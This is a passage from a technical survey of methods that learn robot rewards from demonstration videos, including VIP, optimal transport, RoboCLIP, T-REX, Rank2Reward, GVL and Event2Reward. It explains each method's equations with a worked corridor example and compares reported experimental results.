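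The loss is zero if the round trip ends at the frame where it started. A network that gave every frame the same embedding would do badly. In a four-frame video, μ would always be 2.5, so the loss for frame 4 would be 2.25. The network therefore has to distinguish the stages of the task using things that both videos show.

The reward is then

r(o) = −‖φ(o) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average embedding of the final frames of all the demonstrations, and κ is the average distance between the first frames and g. The formula does not mention time, so a robot can take as long as it needs. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) uses the same form of reward.

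Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL in a simulation where a robot sweeps three pieces of debris into a target zone. The four robots were a gripper and sticks of three lengths. The gripper took more than twice as long on average as the longest stick to finish the task. For each robot, they learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by each of the other three. The robot learned faster with this reward than with those from three alternative methods, including a single-camera time-contrastive network. They also used XIRL to learn a reward from videos of people pushing an object, and a simulated arm learned to do the same with this reward. They had not yet trained a real robot with XIRL.

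All the training videos showed successes, so the reward for a failure depends on how the network generalises. In one example, an arm that collided with a drawer instead of opening it still received a partial reward for moving towards it. This helps an agent early in training find the drawer, but the reward can rise while the drawer stays shut. Demonstrations that end in failure cause another problem, because their final frames count towards the goal. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies this problem.

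### One embedding for many tasks

Time-contrastive networks and XIRL need videos of the particular task. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, wanted a single embedding that would work for new tasks. They trained it on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people's everyday activities. Their method, VIP, treats the last frame of each clip as the goal g. If d(o) stands for ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, the loss is

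L(φ) = (1 − γ) E[d(first frame)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(next frame) − d(current frame))]

The paper's final equation prints the last two distances with the opposite signs, but its derivation and its code give the version above.

The first term pulls the first and last frames of each clip together. The second term covers pairs of consecutive frames from anywhere in the clip. The 1 is the penalty for taking one more step before reaching the goal. The exponent is zero when the current frame's distance to the goal equals 1 plus γ times the next frame's distance. If the current frame is closer than that, the exponent is positive and the loss rises steeply, which pushes earlier frames further from the goal than later ones.

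In the corridor with γ = 0.9, distances of 2.71, 1.9, 1 and 0 for positions 1 to 4 make every exponent zero. The loss is then 0.1 × 2.71, or about 0.27, compared with 1 for a network that gives every image the same embedding. Each distance is the discounted number of steps left, which is why Ma and colleagues treat the negative distance as a value function. The loss does not involve actions, so the network can be trained on ordinary video.

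To use VIP, a person supplies a goal image. The robot's reward at each step is the reduction in distance, d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁). Without discounting, this has the form of potential shaping, so the robot gets no net reward by moving back and forth.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, each filmed from three angles. They used a standard trajectory optimiser, which tried 32 sequences of actions at each step and favoured those whose final image was closest to the goal. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks. With more sequences per step, its success rate rose to about 44%, while those of the strongest rival embeddings often fell. More search finds actions with higher rewards, so a falling success rate means that rewards rose without progress on the task, which Ma and colleagues call reward hacking. They attribute VIP's advantage to its smoother distances to the goal, which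 temporarily rise less often during a successful video.

They also used VIP on a real robot arm with about 20 demonstrations of each task. They used the reward to improve behavioural cloning by giving more weight to recorded actions that brought the image closer to the goal. The table shows success rates over ten trials. R3M is an earlier embedding trained on the same videos with a time-contrastive loss and written descriptions.

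| Task | VIP, plain cloning | VIP, weighted by reward | R3M, plain cloning | R3M, weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Pushing a bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Placing a melon | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Folding a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The weighting helped on every task with VIP, but only on the two simpler tasks with R3M. An embedding trained with VIP's loss on only the 20 demonstrations failed completely, so the large collection of human video was essential.

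### Detours, small objects and camera angles

A robot sometimes has to move away from the goal image to reach it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, gives the example of a robot that pulls back to get a better grip. Pulling back is progress, but it can lower a distance-based reward.

Suppose the corridor has a locked door between positions 3 and 4, the key is at position 1, and the robot starts at position 2. The robot needs four moves to get the key and reach the goal. If the embedding reflects only the robot's position, fetching the key counts as moving away from the goal. A planner that looks only two moves ahead and scores the final image will instead send the robot to position 3, where it is stuck at the door, five moves from the goal. A planner that looked far enough ahead would send the robot for the key despite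 the temporary drop in score, but the optimiser in the VIP experiments looked only 12 actions ahead.

Small objects cause a different problem. VIP's network, a ResNet-50, divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and averages its features over all 49 regions, so a change in one region moves the average only 1/49 as much as the same change in all of them. A task's success may depend on whether a latch is open, but the latch takes up far less of the image than the robot's arm.

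The camera angle also matters. VIP's rewards correlated strongly with hand-written ones for 8 of the 12 kitchen tasks, but Ma and colleagues counted a task if the correlation was strong from at least one of the three angles. A user with a single camera may have it at an angle where the correlation is weaker.

### Matching a whole demonstration

A demonstration shows the way to the goal as well as the goal itself, so a reward can give credit for the steps in between. Optimal transport is one way to compare two whole videos without matching them by time step. Suppose both have T frames. Each frame of the robot's attempt has a weight of 1/T to distribute among the demonstration's frames, each of which must receive 1/T in total. Moving weight from frame t of the attempt to frame t' of the demonstration costs the distance between their embeddings, C(t, t'), for each unit of weight. The optimal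 plan μ* has the lowest total cost, and the reward for frame t is its share of that cost with the sign reversed:

r(oₜ) = −Σ C(t, t') μ*(t, t'), summed over the demonstration's frames t'

*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) combined the optimal transport reward with behavioural cloning. The robot starts with a policy cloned from the demonstration and improves it by practising with this reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to the clone at first, and weakens as the new policy's actions reach higher Q-values than the clone's. On 14 real tasks, with one demonstration and an hour of practice each, the robot succeeded 90.1% of the time on average. Cloning alone succeeded 36.1% of the time, and an adversarial method with the same cloned start and penalty succeeded 14.6% of the time. The robot's starting position varied, but the goals and the camera stayed fixed, which makes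 frames easier to compare. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) continues work on such rewards.

Optimal transport ignores the order of the frames, and it requires the robot to spend as long at each stage as the demonstrator did. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor pauses at position 2, so the video shows positions 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4. The table compares four attempts, using the ideal embedding that places the positions at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The last column uses dynamic time warping, which matches frames in order but allows one frame to match several in the other video. The two columns have different scales, so only the ranking within each column matters.

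| Attempt | Positions | Optimal transport | Dynamic time warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the pause | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips the pause and waits at the goal | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Never reaches the goal | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | −0.06 | −0.33 |
| Runs backwards | 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0 | −2.67 |

With optimal transport, the robot that never reaches the goal scores higher than the one that gets there early, and running the task backwards gets a perfect score. Dynamic time warping corrects both mistakes. Haldar and colleagues' robot was probably protected from the worst of these errors because it started from a clone, so it already performed the steps in roughly the right order and at the right speed. *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) lists a form of dynamic time warping and ordered-coverage alignment (ORCA) among the methods that handle differences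 in timing. ORCA rewards a robot for covering the demonstrated frames in order.

### Similarity to a sentence

A person can also describe the goal in words. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, gives an image and a matching caption similar embeddings. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses this similarity as a reward, in a method called VLM-RM. The reward is the dot product s · g, where s is the embedding of the current image and g is the embedding of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", both scaled to length 1. The method needs no demonstration and no further training of CLIP.

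An optional second sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", describes the scene without the goal. Let b be its embedding and let proj(s) be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The reward becomes

R = 1 − ½‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

With α = 0, this equals s · g, and with α = 1, it measures only where the image lies between the two sentences. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

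Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses with the plain version of the reward. One person judged 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

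Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this robot, which has round feet. The other two difficult poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot detect such small differences.

The appearance of the simulation mattered as much as the pose. In the original simulation, the robot learned to kneel with a success rate of only 36%. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Maksyuta and colleagues consider the need to adjust textures and camera angles for each task a serious weakness. The robot also learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

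### Similarity to a video

A single image may not show whether a robot is opening a drawer or closing it. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares whole videos, using a model trained on short clips of people's everyday activities with written descriptions. The robot receives a reward only at the end of an attempt. This reward is the dot product between the embedding of the attempt's video and the embedding of either a sentence describing the task or a single demonstration video.

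On simulated tasks such as closing a drawer, robots trained this way did two to three times as well as robots trained with GAIL or AIRL. All the methods had one demonstration or description, but GAIL and AIRL also had access to the exact state of the simulation. Even a phone video of a person opening a fridge could serve as the demonstration for teaching a robot to open a door. Sontakke and colleagues could also edit a demonstration by taking the embedding of a video of a robot pushing a red button, subtracting the embedding of "red button" and adding that of "green drawer". The result gave a usable reward for closing the drawer.

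Replacing the video model with CLIP and comparing only the final image with a sentence made the reward useless. This is compatible with VLM-RM's success with the same kind of model, because a single image can show a pose.

Comparing whole videos also rewards the robot for copying the demonstrator's style, because the similarity score does not distinguish what the demonstrator wanted from how they happened to move. One demonstrator opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist. The robot learned the twirl, missed the handle, and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge.

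On harder tasks, the robot often approached the right object but did not finish, and needed further training on a demonstration with recorded actions. Using several demonstration videos gave worse results than using one, perhaps because an average of several embeddings may not match any successful attempt. Sontakke and colleagues also used the true task reward to choose the best policy from each training run. That reward is not available outside a simulation, so a person would have to monitor progress.

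### Likelihood under a video model

Another way to use demonstration videos is to train a model to predict the next frame, then reward the robot when its own video is predictable. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call this method VIPER. If xₜ is the frame at step t, the reward is

r = log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + β × exploration bonus

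The first part is high when the model gives the next frame a high probability of appearing in an expert's video. The bonus is necessary because the most likely video is not a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues compare this to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. Without the bonus, the robot would learn to produce the most predictable video instead of matching the range of expert behavior.

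The experiments with VIPER covered 28 simulated tasks, including robot control and Atari games. The expert videos came from policies trained on the true reward or from motion planners. VIPER came close to expert performance on the control tasks without using the task reward. On six robot-arm tasks, it did better than a learner trained on the true reward, which came only after a long sequence of correct actions.

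The model learns to predict everything in the picture, whether or not it matters. In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. As soon as the opponent scored a point, the learner's behaviour became erratic, because no such scoreboard had appeared in the videos. Covering the scoreboard during training made the policies more stable.

On the robot-arm tasks, the model sometimes gave high rewards for standing still. Suppose the corridor's demonstrator moves only once every ten frames. The next frame is then identical to the current one 90% of the time, so standing still earns log 0.9, or about −0.1, per frame. Moving earns log 0.1, or about −2.3. With only every tenth frame kept, each new frame shows a move and this incentive disappears. Escontrela and colleagues solved the problem similarly, by keeping every fourth frame.

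### Remedies in recent methods

Liang and colleagues describe several recent methods that address these weaknesses. SPARTA tracks the outlines of individual objects and bases its reward on them, so that small changes don't disappear in an average over the image. HiRE compares the current state with examples of failure as well as success. GORDON represents the scene as a graph of objects and measures the distance to the goal on that graph. Rewarding DINO keeps a general-purpose image model fixed and trains a small network on top of it to rank states in the same order as hand-written rewards.

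Scoring detours correctly requires some knowledge of how to do the task. ProcVLM lists the remaining actions, then estimates progress from that list. A robot that pulls back to improve its grip can receive credit if the list includes this step. But if the list is wrong, the score can rise smoothly while the robot carries out the wrong procedure.

To deal with camera angles, AnyviewMeter combines images from several cameras. This helps only if one of the cameras shows what matters. None of the 27 reward models that Liang and colleagues tested gave a warning when the decisive view was missing.

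## Rewards from the order of video frames

In a video of someone completing a task, later frames usually show the task closer to being finished, so a frame's place in the video can serve as a progress label without manual labeling. In the corridor, a four-frame video of the demonstrator walking from position 1 to position 4 gives the four positions the labels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These labels form one of the feasible rewards. VIP already used frame order to shape distances to a goal image. Other methods train a model to predict the order or the progress directly.

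### Ranking whole attempts

Most IRL methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator is close to optimal, so a robot trained on that reward rarely does much better than the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided this limit by using several demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, needs no recorded actions. It trains a network r(s) to give higher total rewards to recordings that rank higher. For a clip i from a worse recording and a clip j from a better one, the network's predicted probability that j is better is

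P(j is better) = exp(Σ r(s) over j) / (exp(Σ r(s) over i) + exp(Σ r(s) over j))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores. The loss for each pair is −log P(j is better).

Suppose the worse clip shows corridor positions 1, 1, 2 and the better one shows 2, 3, 4. Under the reward (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), the totals are 1/3 and 2, so P is 84% and the loss is 0.17. Under a reward of zero everywhere, both totals are 0, so P is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Any demonstration is optimal under the zero reward, but even this single ranked pair gives it a higher loss than the first reward.

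Learning from ranked demonstrations can also let a robot do better than the best demonstration. Suppose one demonstrator stops at position 2, a better one stops at position 3, and nobody reaches position 4. A network that has learned to give higher rewards further to the right will probably give position 4 the highest reward, and the robot will go there. The recordings do not guarantee this, because a reward that drops after position 3 fits them equally well.

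Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 recordings of each game from partly trained game-playing programs. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. In all but one game, they trained it on pairs of clips of 50 to 100 observations, in which the clip from the better recording never started earlier than the clip from the worse one. This avoided comparing the end of a poor game with the start of a good one, and encouraged rewards that rise as a game goes on. The table shows the best of three training runs.

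| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but its learned reward failed completely in Hero. GAIL did much worse than T-REX, although it was given the demonstrators' actions and better recordings. T-REX's most striking result, in Q*bert, is weak evidence for the quality of the learned reward, which matched the true score poorly in that game. The learner had found that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which happened in none of the demonstrations.

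The rankings in these tests came from the true scores, which are not normally available. When paid online workers compared the recordings instead, their judgments agreed with the scores for only 63 to 88% of pairs across the games, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On three simulated walking and running tasks, Brown and colleagues tried ranking the recordings by when a learning program had produced them during its training. These rankings needed no human comparisons and mostly worked about as well as rankings by true score.

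### Ranking the frames of one video

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, applied the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of frames from the same successful video, always treating the later frame as the better one. The network learns a score u(s) that rises during the video. With the score of the starting frame set to zero, the probability that frame s is further along than the start is

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s)))

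and the basic reward is log p(s). If the corridor's positions have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the rewards are −0.69, −0.31, −0.13 and −0.05.

The network was trained only on frames from the demonstrations, so its scores elsewhere can be arbitrary. Suppose the corridor has a side room that no demonstrator entered, and the network happens to give it a p of 0.99. The reward there is −0.01, higher than at position 4, so the robot would go to the side room and stay. Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem in a simulated maze, where the ranking network gave high values to areas the demonstrators had never visited.

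Their solution is to penalise the robot for visiting different states from the demonstrator. They train a discriminator D(s) as in GAIL, but on frames alone. The ratio D/(1 − D) then estimates how much more often the demonstrator visits a state than the robot does. The full reward is

r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 and D = 0.05 in the side room, its reward drops to about −2.95. Once the robot visits the same states as the demonstrator, the second term disappears, but the ranking term still rises towards the goal.

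Yang and colleagues tested Rank2Reward on eight tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a table-top robot arm. It clearly beat the alternatives on four, including hammering and opening a drawer, but an optimal transport reward did better on pushing an object and opening a door. On a real arm, it learned all six tasks they tried, each in under two hours of practice. GAIL failed completely on three of these and left 60% of the objects on the table in a sweeping task. Rank2Reward needs a new model for each task, and its discriminator is sensitive to changes in the background.

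### Signed distances between frames

A ranking shows which of two frames comes later but not how much later. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network to predict the distance as well. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the target is

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In the four-frame corridor video, the distance from position 2 to position 4 is 2/3, and the distance from 4 to 2 is −2/3. During practice, the robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance from its previous image to its current one. The robot therefore gets about 1/3 for each move to the right, 0 for staying and −1/3 for each move to the left.

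The pairs in reverse order teach the network that some movements undo progress, even though every video shows a success. Training also uses nearby frames more often than distant ones, because the reward always compares neighbouring frames. Without the reversed pairs, success rates dropped sharply on two tasks where failed grasps are common, because the model scored some failures as partial successes.

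Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, each with 100 videos and no recorded actions. They compared it with eight alternatives:

- three other rewards based on progress, namely Rank2Reward, VIP and PROGRESSOR, which estimates where a frame lies between a starting image and a goal image
- three methods that compare the robot's behaviour with the videos, namely GAIfO, optimal transport and a version of optimal transport that adjusts the discount factor during training
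- behavioural cloning with the expert's actions
- reinforcement learning with Meta-World's own hand-written reward, which scores every step.

TimeRewarder had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten tasks. It also beat the hand-written reward on nine tasks, reaching nearly perfect success with 200,000 steps of practice per task. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand-written reward gives too little guidance before the gripper touches the object. The robot received a separate reward for completing the task, so it did not need the videos to recognise success.

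On three tasks, they replaced most of the simulated videos with videos of people. Twenty human videos alone and one simulated video alone both gave low success rates, but combining them worked much better.

This method has trouble when a task passes through the same scene twice. In the corridor with the locked door, a successful robot fetches the key from position 1 before it walks to the goal, so the video shows positions 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. If the camera does not show whether the robot has the key, moving from position 2 to position 1 looks like one step forward in some training pairs and one step back in others. The network averages these, so the robot gets no reward for fetching the key, while walking to the locked door still earns a positive reward. Liu and colleagues propose giving the network several recent frames so that it can tell the two visits apart.

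### Scoring shuffled frames

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such models contain a lot of general knowledge about how tasks unfold. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used one to score progress without further training. In their method, generative value learning (GVL), the model receives 30 frames and a description of the task, then estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each frame.

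If the frames are in order, the model tends to produce steadily rising percentages whether the attempt succeeds or fails. GVL therefore shuffles all but the first frame, so that the model has to score each frame by its content. The first frame stays in place because the direction of the video could otherwise be unclear, since a video of someone opening a drawer looks much like a reversed video of someone closing it. The model also receives its earlier answers as input when it scores each new frame, which keeps the percentages consistent.

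To evaluate the scores, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the true order of the frames:

VOC = rank correlation(v₁, …, v_T; 1, …, T)

The VOC is 1 if the scores put all the frames in the right order, about 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. With n frames and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a frame's true and predicted rank. Suppose the model gives the four corridor frames scores of 0, 60, 50 and 100. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the VOC is 1 − 6 × 2/60 = 0.8. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 100 would give a perfect VOC, because only the order counts.

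GVL used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. On one large set of robot demonstrations, its VOC averaged 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model scored each frame separately. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the median VOC was only 0.12, but rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one scored example of the task.

Ma and colleagues also used VOC to judge recordings. They classified an attempt as successful if its VOC was above 0.5. This was correct for 71% of attempts in a set where about half succeeded. When the frames weren't shuffled, successful and failed attempts had nearly the same VOCs. But a low VOC can mean a bad recording or an error by the model. DROID, a collection of household robot demonstrations, averaged −0.01, apparently because many of its camera views hid the arm or the object.

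Poor scores can also make a robot perform worse. On seven real-world tasks for two-armed robots, Ma and colleagues used GVL to give more weight to demonstrated actions that raised the score. This improved the success rate on four tasks but lowered it on the two with the lowest VOCs (taking gears off a board and opening a drawer). In both, the camera view was not detailed enough to show progress.

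VOC suits tasks whose steps have one natural order, but is less informative for repetitive ones such as wiping or stirring. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey that any score that rises with time agrees with the frame order. A score that measured only elapsed time would therefore have a perfect VOC on every video.

### Rewarding the robot for being in order

Rank-Then-Act turns this correlation into the reward itself. Maksyuta and colleagues first train a vision-language model to put shuffled frames from expert videos in order, then stop changing it. While the robot or game-playing program practises, the method does the following:

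1. Every 15 steps, take the last 15 images.
2. Keep the oldest image in place and shuffle the rest.
3. Ask the model to rank the shuffled images by progress.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the model's ranking and the order in which the images occurred.
5. Repeat with another shuffle and use the average correlation as the reward.

If the corridor robot walks from position 1 to position 4, the model's ranking matches the true order and the reward is 1. If it walks backwards and the model ranks the frames in reverse, the reward is −1. The reward depends only on the order of the progress scores, so they don't need to be on the same scale for every task.

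Maksyuta and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle game, Catrap, and the first level of a Kirby game. The learner received no reward from either game. The table shows average success rates over five training runs.

| Reward | Catrap level 2 | Catrap level 4 | Catrap level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVL with the same model before training | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| VLM-RM | 40% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
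| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | not tested |
| Reward for finishing the level | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |

Results varied widely between runs on the harder levels, but the advantage on levels 2 and 4 was large. A scorer trained only on Meta-World videos of a robot arm did about as well in these games, with 100%, 87%, 53% and 13%. One trained on videos of people assembling sofas reached 100%, 7%, 20% and 0%. Some of the ability to order frames evidently carries over between very different tasks, though not reliably.

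On Meta-World tasks, Rank-Then-Act beat Rank2Reward when both used only their ranking rewards, but did worse than methods that also had a discriminator. Maksyuta and colleagues suspect that their scorer sometimes gives high correlations to movements that look plausible but fail. The window length also matters. On a trajectory that repeatedly went forwards and backwards, the total reward from short windows kept growing although the robot made no overall progress. Very long windows gave almost no signal, and medium ones worked best.

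### What a clock label misses

A label based on elapsed time rises by the same amount in every frame, whatever happens in that frame. In the earlier video of the demonstrator pausing in the corridor, the positions are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4. Dividing each frame's number by 6 gives the three frames at position 2 labels of 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67. A model given one frame at a time can only learn their average, 0.5, which does little harm, but a model given all the frames so far can learn to count waiting at position 2 as progress.

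Mistakes cause a worse problem. If a robot drops a cup in the sixth of ten frames and then picks it up, the clock label for the seventh frame is 0.7, higher than before the drop. Even if it never picks the cup up, the last frame gets a label of 1. Training only on clean successes avoids these false labels but gives the model no examples of mistakes. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event2Reward* that the model may then score a setback during practice as progress and reward the actions that caused it.

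### Playing videos backwards

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create artificial setbacks by rewinding successful videos. Their model reads the frames so far and a written instruction, and predicts t/T for frame t of a T-frame video. Some training videos play forwards to a random frame i and then backwards for k frames. The labels fall during the backward part, to (i − 1)/T, (i − 2)/T and so on. With ten frames, i = 6 and k = 3, the labels are

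0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3

If the video starts playing backward just after the robot grasps a cup, the robot appears to let go of it. The model must also predict zero progress throughout a video when the instruction belongs to a different one, so that its predictions come to depend on what the robot is doing and not only on whether it is moving smoothly.

A model given the position of each frame could predict the reward from those positions alone instead of from the images. ReWiND therefore marks only the first frame, which is enough to distinguish pushing from pulling.

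Zhang and colleagues trained the reward on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from a public collection of robot data. They then gave robots written instructions for new tasks, without any demonstrations. In simulation, the robots did about twice as well as with earlier learned rewards. On a real two-armed robot, practising with the reward raised the success of its initial policies about fivefold. A person still had to tell the robot when it had succeeded.

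Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, also use frame order and reversed segments to label real videos. Their model writes out what has changed and what remains to be done before giving each progress score. For simulated videos, they add random actions to the demonstrations, which cause actual setbacks, and calculate progress from the objects' positions.

Nie and colleagues point out that rewinding cannot produce new kinds of failure. A rewound video can only show scenes from the original success, so it never shows a cup lying on its side or a robot holding the wrong object. A lifted cup travels back to the table in the gripper instead of falling.

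### Comparing successes with failures

Robot laboratories have many recordings of real failures, but it is hard to say how much progress each frame shows. A robot that carries a cup halfway and drops it might be at 50%, 10% or 0%. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons instead, as T-REX did. A failed attempt needs no progress labels if the model only has to learn that a successful attempt at the same task is better.

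Robometer is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and three outputs. It estimates progress in each frame, the probability that the task is complete in each frame, and which of two videos carries out the instruction better. Training adds up the errors on all three. The pairs of videos come from three sources:

- **Different quality:** two attempts at the same task, such as a demonstration and a failure.
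- **Different tasks:** two successful videos, only one of which matches the instruction. The other gets progress labels of zero.
- **Different direction:** part of a successful video, played forwards and rewound.

Each video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality. The training set contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

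Robometer's scores ranked frames and attempts better than those of earlier models on recordings from six new settings and other test sets, raising rank correlation by an average of 14%. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also report that robots trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. The comparisons helped even when all the original recordings were successful, because the model still learned from mismatched and rewound videos.

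T-REX compares attempts using the sum of their rewards, so every ranked pair changes the reward directly. Robometer uses a separate output for the comparison, so an unlabelled failure influences the progress scores only through the parts of the network that the outputs share. Even a direct comparison of whole attempts would not show when the robot made its mistake. Nie and colleagues note that a failed attempt can contain real progress and a successful one can contain setbacks.

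### Grading the result

The model in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) grades whole attempts rather than individual frames, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how much of the task the robot completed.

They chose grades after comparing three kinds of learned reward on three simulated tasks. Robots trained with the five grades, or with a continuous progress score, learned almost as fast as with the true success signal. Robots trained with a learned judgment of success or failure did much worse. The true signal was also either success or failure, so the learned model's mistakes caused the disadvantage, not the type of reward. Mistakes do more harm in a success-or-failure judgment, where any error reverses the reward, than in grades, where an error of one grade preserves most of the information.

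The available robot data again consisted mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues turned some of them into failures. They changed a video's instruction, either to a different task or to one that almost matched the video. For example, a video of a robot putting an apple in a bowl becomes a failure if "bowl" in the instruction is changed to "plate". They also cut videos short, so that a complete success became an attempt with partial progress. These methods produced about 54,000 examples, and they added real successes and failures from another collection.

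In the simulated tests, models that graded more accurately also trained better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real robot, grades from the version with 8 billion parameters led to more success than grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, but less than grades from people. However, a single grade at the end gives no guidance during the attempt, and a shortened video shows an unfinished task but not a dropped object.

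### Marking setbacks in real recordings

Nie and colleagues use real failures and also show the model where they happen. Their method starts from the observation that a person can rarely say how much progress a drop has cost, but can easily see that there is less progress after the drop than before it. Clean successes still have clock labels, which fix the scale of the scores. In other recordings, annotators mark four kinds of event:

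- **Stall:** the robot makes no progress for a while.
- **Setback and recovery:** the robot loses progress and later regains it.
- **No further progress:** the robot gets no closer before the recording ends.
- **Unrecovered setback:** the robot loses progress and never regains it.

Each event leads to a comparison between moments in the same recording. For a setback followed by a recovery, let pₐ be the model's score before the setback, pᵣ its score after the recovery, and pₜ its score at a moment in between. The loss is

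[pₜ − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m]₊²

where [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero and m is a required margin. Suppose the model gives 0.6 before a robot drops a cup, 0.65 after it has lifted the cup again, and 0.7 while the cup is on the table. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is (0.7 − 0.6 + 0.1)² = 0.04. It falls to zero once the middle score is 0.5 or lower. Training treats the two outer scores as fixed in this comparison, so the model has to lower the score during the setback and cannot simply raise the others.

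The robot's reward is the ordinary task reward plus γpₜ₊₁ − pₜ, where pₜ is the score at time t. The added term has the form of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, if the score falls from 0.6 to 0.5 when the cup drops, the term adds 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15. If the model's score instead rises with elapsed time and reaches 0.7, the term adds 0.63 − 0.6 = 0.03, and the robot gets a small reward for dropping the cup.

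The annotations come from about 100,000 recordings of real robots. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators marked the events independently, and other people settled disagreements. In one set of 8,146 recordings, the model's label for the main type of event matched the human label 88% of the time.

On 40 simulated tasks, Event2Reward raised the average success rate by 18 percentage points compared with training on the task reward alone. Nie and colleagues also trained real robots for 30 minutes per task on three insertion tasks, which require precise movements, and three tasks that involve handling objects:

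| Reward | Insertion tasks | Object-handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| With Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| With Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Event2Reward used a newer base model than Robometer here, which may account for part of the difference. In a more controlled comparison on four simulated tasks, every version used Robometer's base model and the same starting point. Adding event comparisons to the clock labels improved the trained robots more than adding preferences between whole attempts did. Using clock labels and event comparisons together also worked better than using either alone. The drawback is that someone has to find the moments when things went wrong, which clock labels alone don't require.

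## How image-based rewards relate to inverse reinforcement learning

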